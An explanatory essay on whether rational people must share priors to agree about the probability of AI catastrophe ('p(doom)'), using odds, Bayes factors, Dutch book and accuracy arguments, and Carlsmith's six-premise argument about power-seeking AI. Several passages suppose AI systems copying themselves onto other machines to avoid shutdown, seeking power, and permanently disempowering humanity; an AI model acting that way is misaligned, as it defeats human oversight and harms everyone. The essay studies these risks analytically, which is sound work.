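# Does rational agreement on AI catastrophe require shared priors or only coherent beliefs?

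## The disagreement over AI catastrophe and the terms used to describe it

Researchers, company founders and professional forecasters disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Many of them state their view as a probability, informally called "p(doom)", and their estimates range from nearly zero to nearly one. Probability theory has exact rules for how a person's degrees of belief should fit together and change with new evidence, and Bayesians treat those rules as standards of rational belief. They have long argued over whether two people who follow the rules must end up agreeing, and whether they would need to start with the same degrees of belief to do so. AI catastrophe is a hard case for both questions because there is no record of past cases to consult.

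AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, revisits a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median had risen to 10%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

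Some individuals give estimates more extreme than the survey results, in both directions. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the figure at 99.99%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls extinction the most likely outcome in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, regards every estimate as a wild guess but thinks catastrophe is much less likely than nuclear war. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, lists his view as effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%, but adds that people who give such numbers are reporting a gut feeling.

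Some people decline to give a probability of AI catastrophe. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 analysis of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so nobody can validly assign one to AI doom. Anyone who accepts that argument has no number to which the rules of probability could apply.

### Credences, odds and evidence

A 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. For simplicity, we can treat these medians as the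 views of two people, a concerned forecaster and a sceptical forecaster, although the members of each group also disagreed with one another.

Each of the two numbers is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim as a probability from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of probability. For example, the concerned forecaster has a credence of 0.25 in catastrophe, so coherence requires a credence of 0.75 that no catastrophe will happen. A prior is a person's credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. The posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next. An initial prior is a credence held before any evidence. No adult literally has one, but philosophers use the idea to describe what is left of someone's opinion after subtracting everything they have learned.

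The standard rule for getting from prior to posterior is conditionalisation: the new credence in a claim equals the old credence in that claim given the evidence learned. The rule is easiest to apply in odds, which set the credence in a claim against the credence in its denial. A credence of 25% is 0.25 against 0.75, or odds of 1:3. A credence of 0.1% is 0.001 against 0.999, or 1:999. With C for catastrophe and E for the evidence, conditionalisation gives

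P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last fraction is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (The formula comes from writing out P(C | E) as P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E), doing the same for "not C", and dividing one by the other, whereupon P(E) cancels.)

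Suppose an independent testing group reports that an AI system can copy itself onto other machines and avoid shutdown. Suppose also that both forecasters would have given such a report a probability of 0.8 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it is not (the numbers are invented). The Bayes factor is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so each forecaster multiplies their odds of catastrophe by 4.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster | Ratio of their odds | Gap in percentage points |
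|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1:3 (25%) | 1:999 (0.1%) | 333 | 24.9 |
| After the report | 4:3 (57.1%) | 4:999 (0.4%) | 333 | 56.7 |

The two people have learned the same thing and agree completely about its weight, yet they are now more than twice as far apart in percentage points. The ratio of their odds is still 333, because the same factor multiplied both. It therefore makes more sense to measure their disagreement by the log-odds gap, which is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, in bits. One bit is a doubling of the odds, so a ratio of 333 is about 8.4 bits. Suppose the sceptic alone receives eight findings, each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, and each independent of the others in either case. The findings would move the sceptic from 1:999 to 256:999, a credence of about 20%, which is still below where the concerned forecaster began.

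Near 0% and 100%, small differences in probability can become large differences in bits. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, while Scribner gives it as 99.99%. The figures differ by less than one percentage point, but their odds are 99:1 and 9,999:1, a gap of 6.7 bits, which is not so far from the gap between the two forecasters. This difference deserves little weight, since someone who says "99.99%" in conversation is probably expressing near-certainty and has hardly worked out the last two digits. The zeros in the researchers' survey are similarly hard to take literally, because a credence of 0 has odds of 0:1, which no Bayes factor, however large, can raise.

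### Four meanings of "we have different priors"

People who have argued for a long time without reaching agreement may conclude that they simply have "different priors". The phrase covers at least four situations, and what would help in one is useless in another.

In the strict sense, the sceptic and the concerned person have different initial priors, so they would reach different credences even if they had all the same evidence and conditionalised on it without error. Rosenberg and colleagues found a disagreement that loosely resembles this. The sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The resemblance is only loose because both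 starting points are generalisations from history, and each side can look up the history the other relies on. The difference in priors may instead lie in each side's judgement about which of these histories the arrival of powerful AI is most like.

The two may also disagree because they know different things. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. If missing background explained the disagreement, learning these concepts would resolve it. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who already fear a catastrophe have a reason to learn the terms, and most of the safety researchers in Field's sample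 came through a single fellowship programme. Missing background also does little to explain the disagreement between the pair in the running example. Participants in the 2023 study could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet neither group changed its views much.

A third possibility is that both people have the same evidence but assign it different Bayes factors. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), this was the most influential new evidence behind a sharp rise in alarm among people who fear an AI takeover. But Anthropic had redacted the most important data, and a sceptic of takeover scenarios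 wrote that the report "is missing too much". If the concerned forecaster gives a report like this a Bayes factor of 4 and the sceptical forecaster gives it 1, the first forecaster's probability rises to 57%, the second's stays at 0.1%, and the gap between them grows from 8.4 to 10.4 bits.

In Bayesian terms, this disagreement about evidence is also a difference in priors. Before the report came out, each person already had a credence in how likely such a report would be if a catastrophe were coming. A person's full prior covers every combination of claims and possible evidence, so two people can agree on the probability of catastrophe and still update in different directions on the next piece of news. The participants in the 2023 study seem to have differed in this way too. The concerned group put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust as a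 guide to the future.

The two may instead be giving probabilities for different events. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a catastrophic threshold, the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Its median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe on that scale by 2100 a probability of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who gives 10% for that event does not contradict a colleague who gives 1% for extinction. Deadlines also vary. In a post quoted by Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at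 more than 10%, whereas the deadline in the running example is 2100.

The concerned and the sceptical forecaster answered the same question, so a difference in definitions did not produce the 8.4-bit gap between them. The gap is much smaller on a different question. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including major declines in population and very low human well-being. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. As odds these are 2:3 and 3:7, which differ by a factor of about 1.6, or 0.6 bits. The wider question changed both the outcome and the deadline, so we cannot tell from these medians which change mattered more. However, the concerned group concentrated their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

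A dispute over definitions may partly be a dispute over values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, separates disagreement that better evidence could resolve, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disagreement that is mostly normative, such as who should bear responsibility for it. Whether a comfortable life under the permanent direction of AI systems counts as a catastrophe is probably a normative question, and two people with identical expectations about such a future could still state different probabilities of "doom".

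People can agree on a definition of catastrophe and can often share what they know. Differences in their initial priors, including the Bayes factors built into them, are harder to remove, and Bayesians disagree about whether reason gives any grounds for removing them. Subjective Bayesians require a rational person's prior to be coherent but impose few further rules, if any. On their view, the concerned forecaster with a credence of 25% and the sceptical one with a credence of 0.1% may both be rational, so long as each one's other credences fit with that number and each revises it properly. Objective Bayesians hold that further rules narrow the range of rational priors, in the strongest version to exactly one. On that version, the two forecasters cannot both be rational if they have the same evidence.

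### Three senses of rational agreement

"Rational people would agree" can mean that they would agree now, after a conversation, or in the long run. Agreement may require shared priors in some of these cases and only coherent beliefs in others.

As a claim about the present, it means that rational people with the same evidence must agree even before they talk. If the two forecasters have the same evidence, at least one of them is already making a mistake, though the claim doesn't identify which one. Coherence doesn't require this agreement, since a person who assigns 0.25 to catastrophe and 0.75 against it satisfies the axioms, and so does a person who assigns 0.001 and 0.999. Finding a mistake in either person's probability of catastrophe by itself requires a rule about which priors are reasonable.

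The claim about conversation is that rational people will agree once they exchange opinions, because each can treat the other's credence as evidence about what the other knows. Its best-known support is a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the theorem as saying that rational Bayesians with identical priors must have identical posteriors if those posteriors, and the rationality of everyone involved, are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The same paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest posteriors common knowledge. Because the theorem assumes a shared prior, two people who lack one can exchange opinions, accept the proof and still hold different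 credences.

The long-run claim is that rational people will agree once enough evidence arrives, even if, like the two forecasters, they start 8.4 bits apart with neither at fault. For AI catastrophe, that evidence is hard to get in time. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tests predictions by tying them to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting, but points out that waiting is of little use when the prediction is that everyone will die. Evidence that comes in time has to be indirect, and Harford suggests that smaller, observable losses might tell us something about larger ones. Some such evidence may well arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. But how much an event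 of that size should change anyone's credence in extinction depends on its Bayes factor, and the concerned and sceptical forecasters may assign it different ones.

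## What coherence requires of a set of probabilities

A person's credences are coherent if and only if they satisfy three axioms. Every credence lies between 0 and 1. A logical truth, such as "either there will be an AI catastrophe or there won't", has a credence of 1. Under the third axiom, additivity, if two claims cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of her credences in each. Her credences in a claim and its denial must therefore sum to 1, because the two cannot both be true and one of them must be.

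Philosophers have two main arguments, one about bets and one about accuracy, that a person's degrees of belief should follow the same rules as the probabilities of dice rolls.

### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s treated a credence as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim should think $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, whether she is buying or selling it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to her but together lose her money whatever happens.

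Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that some testing group will report next year that an AI system has copied itself onto other machines, and a credence of 0.5 that no group will. For each claim, a bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, charging $60 for the first and $50 for the second. She has paid $110 and exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses $10 either way. If her credences were 0.6 and 0.3, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $90 and collect $100. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two credences sum to 1.

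The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a similar way to exploit a violation of each axiom. It also describes a converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955: if a person's credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. The argument depends on this theorem because if coherent people could also be guaranteed a loss, the risk of one would give nobody a reason to be coherent.

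One objection is that she can refuse to bet, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that the same incoherent prices would let a generous bookmaker guarantee her a profit, by buying the two tickets from her for $110 when together they can only pay $100. He calls this a "Czech book". The possibility of a sure gain seems to count in favour of incoherence if the possibility of a sure loss counts against it.

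The usual reply, which goes back to Ramsey, treats the lost money as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. The two tickets together are worth exactly $100 in every outcome, so someone whose separate prices for them add up to $110 has put two values on the same thing. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, compares incoherence to ordinary inconsistency. Believing P while disbelieving "P or Q" is plainly a mistake, and believing P more strongly than "P or Q" looks like the same mistake applied to degrees of belief.

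This reply assumes that a rational person values bets by her credences and that the values of separate bets add up. Values measured in money don't always add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and would take either of two $2 gambles but not both. According to the entry, one can still defend the axioms as something like rules of consistency, given substantial assumptions about how beliefs guide choices.

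### The accuracy argument

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argues that incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be, which gives even someone with no interest in money a reason to be coherent. The ideal credence in a claim is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a credence is more accurate the closer it is to that ideal. One way to measure the distance is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between each credence and its ideal, so a lower score is better.

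Joyce's example is a person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its denial. If the claim is true, the ideal credences are 1 and 0, so hers are off by 0.4 and 0.2, and her score is the average of the squared errors, (0.16 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.10. The table compares her with someone whose credences are both 0.1 higher, and therefore coherent because they add up to 1.

| Credence in the claim and in its denial | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
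|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 (incoherent) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (coherent) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The coherent credences are more accurate whether the claim is true or false, so she could have known that they would be before finding out which it was. De Finetti had already proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every case, as measured by the Brier score and similar measures. Joyce extended the result to any measure of accuracy that satisfies a list of conditions, and defended each condition as a requirement on accuracy itself.

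Critics have attacked those conditions. Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of them are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Later versions of the argument replace Joyce's list with two simpler conditions. The score must change without jumps as credences change, and it must be "strictly proper", meaning that a person with coherent credences always expects her own to score better than any alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the theorem that, for such scores, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible state of the world, and no coherent set has such a rival.

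Joyce later defended strict propriety by arguing that any coherent set of credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence, which would be impossible if a person with those credences considered an alternative equally good. Hájek disputes this. Still, to avoid the newer theorem's conclusion, a critic has to defend scores under which a coherent person can expect to do at least as well by reporting something she doesn't believe.

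Accuracy gives neither forecaster in the running example a reason to change their credence. If a catastrophe happens, the concerned forecaster, with a credence of 25%, scores 0.56 and the sceptical one, with 0.1%, scores 0.998. If it doesn't, the concerned forecaster scores 0.06 and the sceptical one almost zero. Each is more accurate in one outcome, and to know which outcome to plan for, they would need the probability they disagree about.

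### Incoherence in AI forecasts

Some pairs of forecasts are incoherent whatever the evidence about AI shows. A catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100, so nobody can coherently think a catastrophe by 2050 is more likely than one by 2100. Evan Hubinger gives a probability of more than 10% that AI will kill everyone within a decade, so he must also give more than 10% to the same event by 2100. For the same reason, "an AI system ends civilisation by engineering a pandemic" cannot be more probable than "an AI system ends civilisation", even if the detail makes the story easier to believe.

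Conditional forecasts have to add up as well. If F stands for rapid progress in AI, then

P(C) = P(C | F) × P(F) + P(C | not F) × P(not F).

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a catastrophe a probability of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Suppose one person accepts both estimates, regards rapid and slow progress as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 30% chance. Her overall probability of catastrophe must then be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. If she has been telling people 15%, at least one of her numbers has to change. Changing only the chance of rapid progress would not be enough, because the total would still be at most 10%.

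### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by combining the probabilities of separate premises. Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

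| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
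| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith made these estimates in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. To remain coherent, he must also have raised the probability of at least one premise or given more weight to routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Even before this revision, he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

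Nate Soares, one of the reviewers Open Philanthropy invited to comment on the report, regards extinction as the most likely outcome. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% but thought the number "much too low". Someone who thinks so has to give at least one of the six premises a higher probability or assign more probability to catastrophes the premises don't cover.

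Suppose the concerned and the sceptical forecaster both accept all six of Carlsmith's original probabilities and mean the same thing by an existential catastrophe. The concerned forecaster can keep her 25%, because the resulting 5.1% covers only one route to catastrophe and only the years to 2070. Since a catastrophe by 2100 is at least as probable as one by 2070, the sceptic must either raise his 0.1% to at least 5.1% or reject some of the premise probabilities. Coherence allows both, so he may treat his confidence that there will be no catastrophe as a reason to think a premise is less likely than it looked.

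If he rejects a premise, the two of them have at least found out where they disagree. Suppose they treat the six premises as the only route and ignore the years after 2070. If four premises stay at Carlsmith's values, raising the two 40% premises to 88% each gives a total of 25%, and lowering them to 5.6% each gives 0.1%. They would then disagree only about whether safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a complete loss of control. The disagreement could also be spread evenly over all six premises. Giving every premise 79% yields 25%, and giving every premise 32% yields 0.1%, so a factor of 2.5 at each step becomes a factor of 250 in the total. In either case, the axioms give no reason to prefer one person's numbers.

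People who agree on the probability of doom may also disagree about how likely each step towards it is. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use four probabilities: that AI that outperforms humans at all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that nobody can correct initially good goals when they later go wrong (p₄). Doom can come by either of the last two routes, so its probability is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Setting all four at 50% gives 19%. Making the arrival of such AI certain, with 30% for takeover, 30% for bad goals and 50% for uncorrectable ones, gives 20%. Both sets of values are Growiec and Prettner's illustrations. Two people who held them would report almost the same credence in doom, although one gives such AI only an even chance of arriving and the other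 is sure it will arrive but expects humans to stay in charge.

### Do long chains of premises bias the answer?

Critics often complain that Carlsmith's method makes almost anything look unlikely, because it multiplies the probabilities of many premises. People hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will end up with at most 35% after ten premises and 12% after twenty, however strong the case for each. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Forecasters also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If companies have already deployed power-seeking systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, a great deal else has probably gone wrong, and a forecaster who forgets this will give the next premise too low a probability. The conclusion may also be true even if a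 premise is false.

Carlsmith discusses all three problems. He accepts the last and calls his total a lower bound, which he would raise by perhaps a percentage point or two. To test whether the number of premises affected the result, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. His better reply is that short arguments have their own bias, because a person who estimates the conclusion directly can easily overlook how many separate things have to happen first.

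Soares objects to the argument's direction as well as its length. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could also ask what must go right to avoid it. If safety requires three things, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of safety is 51% and the chance of disaster is 49%. Both approaches are legitimate, and a coherent person would get the same probability of disaster from each. Someone who gets 5% from one and 49% from the other has incoherent beliefs, and discovering this is probably more useful to her than either number.

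### Coherence over time

The axioms apply to the credences a person has at one moment. Coherent updating also requires her to conditionalise on what she learns. Both forecasters gave the report of a self-copying AI system a probability of 0.8 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if not, so their credences in the four possible combinations are as follows.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
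|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe and report | 0.20 | 0.0008 |
| Catastrophe, no report | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| No catastrophe, but a report | 0.15 | 0.1998 |
| No catastrophe, no report | 0.60 | 0.7992 |

Each column contains no negative numbers and sums to 1, which is enough to make both forecasters coherent. Every other credence about these two events is a sum of entries in the column, or a ratio of such sums. No set of bets that they consider fair can therefore guarantee either of them a loss. Both can also update coherently. The concerned forecaster has a credence of 0.35 that the report will appear. If it does, her credence in catastrophe rises to 0.20 / 0.35 = 57.1%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.05 / 0.65 = 7.7%.

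The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to update in some other way. Suppose the concerned forecaster plans to move only to 40% if the report appears. At her present credences, she will regard all three of these tickets as fairly priced:

- $20.00 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is both a report and a catastrophe
- $37.14 for a ticket that pays $57.14 if there is no report
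- $6.00 for a ticket that pays $17.14 if there is a report.

She pays $63.14 in all. If no report appears, she collects $57.14 and loses $6. If the report appears, she collects $17.14, and her first ticket now pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Her credence is now 40%, so she will sell the ticket back for $40, and again she loses $6 overall. Her loss is settled before anyone knows whether there will be a catastrophe. But as Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the bookmaker has to know her plan in advance to set the prices. The trap doesn't work on someone who has no plan and just finds herself at 40% after reading the report, so the argument supports only a rule against planning to depart from conditionalisation.

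If a person plans to conditionalise, the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals her present credence. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the things she might learn, exactly one of which will turn out true. Her expected future credence in catastrophe (C) is the sum of P(Eᵢ) × P(C | Eᵢ). Each product equals P(C and Eᵢ) by the definition of conditional probability, and by additivity the products sum to P(C). For the concerned forecaster, this is 0.35 × 57.1% + 0.65 × 7.7%, or 25%.

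So she cannot coherently expect the evidence to make her more worried on average. If she could foresee that, she should be more worried already. She may think a rise in her probability is likely, as long as the possible fall is large enough to balance it. If she sees a 60% chance of it rising to 40%, she must expect it to average 2.5% in the remaining cases. The rule also allows large changes of mind. Carlsmith's move from 5% to over 10% more than doubled his odds, and it was coherent as long as he had not expected his estimate to rise on average.

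The result covers only changes that come from learning. Christensen imagines someone who has taken a drug that will convince him in an hour that he can fly. He should expect his credence to rise, but he should not raise it now. Social pressure can work in a similar way. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he expects this to affect his thinking in ways that don't track the truth. A forecaster about to join such a group, or an AI company full of optimists, could reasonably predict which way her probability of catastrophe will move without treating that prediction as evidence about AI.

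The equality also holds only for a person's expectations about her own credence. The concerned forecaster expects the sceptic's credence to rise on average from 0.1% to about 0.16% once they know whether there is a report. The sceptic expects the concerned forecaster's credence to fall on average from 25% to about 18%. Each coherently expects the evidence to move the other's credence slightly closer to their own, even though the gap between them stays at 8.4 bits whether or not there is a report.

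### Logical omniscience

No real person is coherent, because the axioms demand a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. Philosophers call this standard logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books gives the example of someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard about the proof. She is incoherent on some versions of the axioms, but she is hardly unreasonable, and full confidence would be odd given what she knows. No general procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* sketches a proof that detecting a Dutch book is "NP-hard" even for simple yes-or-no claims, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

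Forecasts about AI involve far more claims than anyone can check against each other. Suppose the sceptical forecaster has never seen Carlsmith's report, and a colleague asks him for the six premise probabilities one at a time. He gives the same answers as Carlsmith, then multiplies them. He has learned nothing new about AI, but he now knows that his credences conflict and that at least one of them has to change. Conditionalisation doesn't determine how, because it assumes he knew the product all along. Philosophers have begun to work out what rationality requires of people who don't know all the logical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic utility cites a 2021 paper by Richard Pettigrew, which develops a suggestion Ian Hacking made in 1967.

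Two people could thus start from the same prior, see the same evidence and still disagree, because one has worked out more of what the prior implies. An argument can change the other's mind without giving her any new facts. Which number she should change depends on how she arrived at each. If the sceptic's 0.1% came from years of careful thought and he made up the six premise probabilities in five minutes, he has good reason to distrust those six first. If he had never thought about the 0.1% until someone asked, he should probably give it up.

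## When shared evidence brings different priors together

Subjective Bayesians allow a rational person to start from almost any coherent prior, so they need to explain why scientists agree about so much. Their explanation is that priors "wash out", meaning that enough shared evidence outweighs people's starting beliefs. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace a strong version of this idea to the statistician Leonard Savage. He held in 1954 that a Bayesian who doesn't give the truth a probability of zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. Two people who both learn the truth must agree, so on this view a strange prior only delays agreement.

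### Two priors about one coin

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with computer simulations, follows two people who watch the same coin without knowing how often it lands heads. Call them Ann and Ben. Before the first toss, Ann gives heads a probability of 1/9 and Ben gives it 8/9. Their priors work as if Ann had already seen one head and eight tails, and Ben eight heads and one tail. After n real tosses with k heads, conditionalisation gives heads on the next toss a probability of

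(1 + k) / (9 + n) for Ann and (8 + k) / (9 + n) for Ben.

The difference is 7 / (9 + n) however the tosses land, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The table shows their credences if 65% of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Heads | Ann's credence in heads next | Ben's credence in heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| 20 | 13 | 48.3% | 72.4% |
| 100 | 65 | 60.6% | 67.0% |
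| 600 | 390 | 64.2% | 65.4% |

Ann and Ben come to agree about the next toss sooner than they agree about everything else. After 600 tosses, Ann thinks it about 62% likely that the coin's long-run share of heads is below 64.8%, while Ben thinks it about 38% likely. QuantEcon measures their disagreement by the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the coin's whole future. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, this difference fell from 0.99 at the start to 0.23 after 600 tosses. Across 80 simulated coins with biases drawn from Ann's prior, it averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time. Ben had considered such coins possible but extremely unlikely, so he needed a great many tails to be convinced.

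### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this kind of convergence, the merging of opinions, doesn't depend on coins. Let P and Q be two people's probability distributions over everything they might ever observe, and let x₁, …, xₙ be their shared observations so far. Their remaining disagreement is

dₙ = the largest value of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| for any event A.

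The condition is that P(A) = 0 exactly when Q(A) = 0, so neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. By the theorem, dₙ then tends to 0 with probability 1 under both P and Q.

The proof tracks the ratio of the data's probability so far under Q to their probability under P. Someone who believes P expects the next observation to leave this ratio unchanged on average. Because the ratio also cannot fall below zero, it must eventually settle. New observations then no longer favour either person's prior, so the two must be making nearly the same predictions. The ratio can settle at a value other than 1. With a 65% coin, it settles where the data are about 76 times more probable under Ben's prior than under Ann's, and by then the two agree about what comes next.

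If the condition fails, shared evidence may not reduce disagreement at all. QuantEcon gives the example of one person who is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another who is certain that it's 75%. Each will attribute any run of tosses to chance, so their disagreement about the long run stays at the maximum however many tosses they see.

The guarantee is also subjective, since "with probability 1" means according to the two people concerned. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) proves a version that does not assume that true probabilities exist. Two forecasters issue probabilities forever, and either their forecasts converge or the outcomes discredit at least one forecaster. That standard suits weather forecasting, where outcomes arrive every day, much better than it suits forecasting human extinction.

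Neither theorem limits how long convergence takes or guarantees that people will get steadily closer. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes in which the distance starts at 0.20 and both people expect the first observation to increase it, one to 0.23 and the other to 0.30. The second observation reveals the outcome and ends the disagreement.

### What shared evidence does to 25% and 0.1%

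The concerned forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of 25%, and the sceptical one gives it 0.1%. Neither probability is 0% or 100%, so the two forecasters satisfy the theorem's condition with respect to catastrophe. Suppose they also accept the same Bayes factor for every piece of evidence. The table shows their credences after evidence of various strengths, where a factor below 1 is evidence against catastrophe.

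| Combined Bayes factor | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 1/33 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 1 (no evidence) | 25% | 0.1% |
| 55 | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 99% |

The log-odds gap is still 8.4 bits in every row. The two forecasters converge only in that the evidence moves both probabilities towards the same end of the scale, where 8.4 bits is a tiny difference in percentage points. That difference can still matter, because at 0.03% and 0.0001% they would disagree by a factor of more than 300 about how much harm to expect a safety measure to prevent.

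Reassuring evidence brings them together much faster than alarming evidence does. Evidence that divides the odds of catastrophe by 33, about five halvings, puts them within one percentage point of each other. Alarming evidence has to multiply the odds by about 100,000, nearly seventeen doublings, to do the same, and it first moves them much further apart. When the odds have been multiplied by 55, she is almost sure of a catastrophe and he still thinks it very unlikely.

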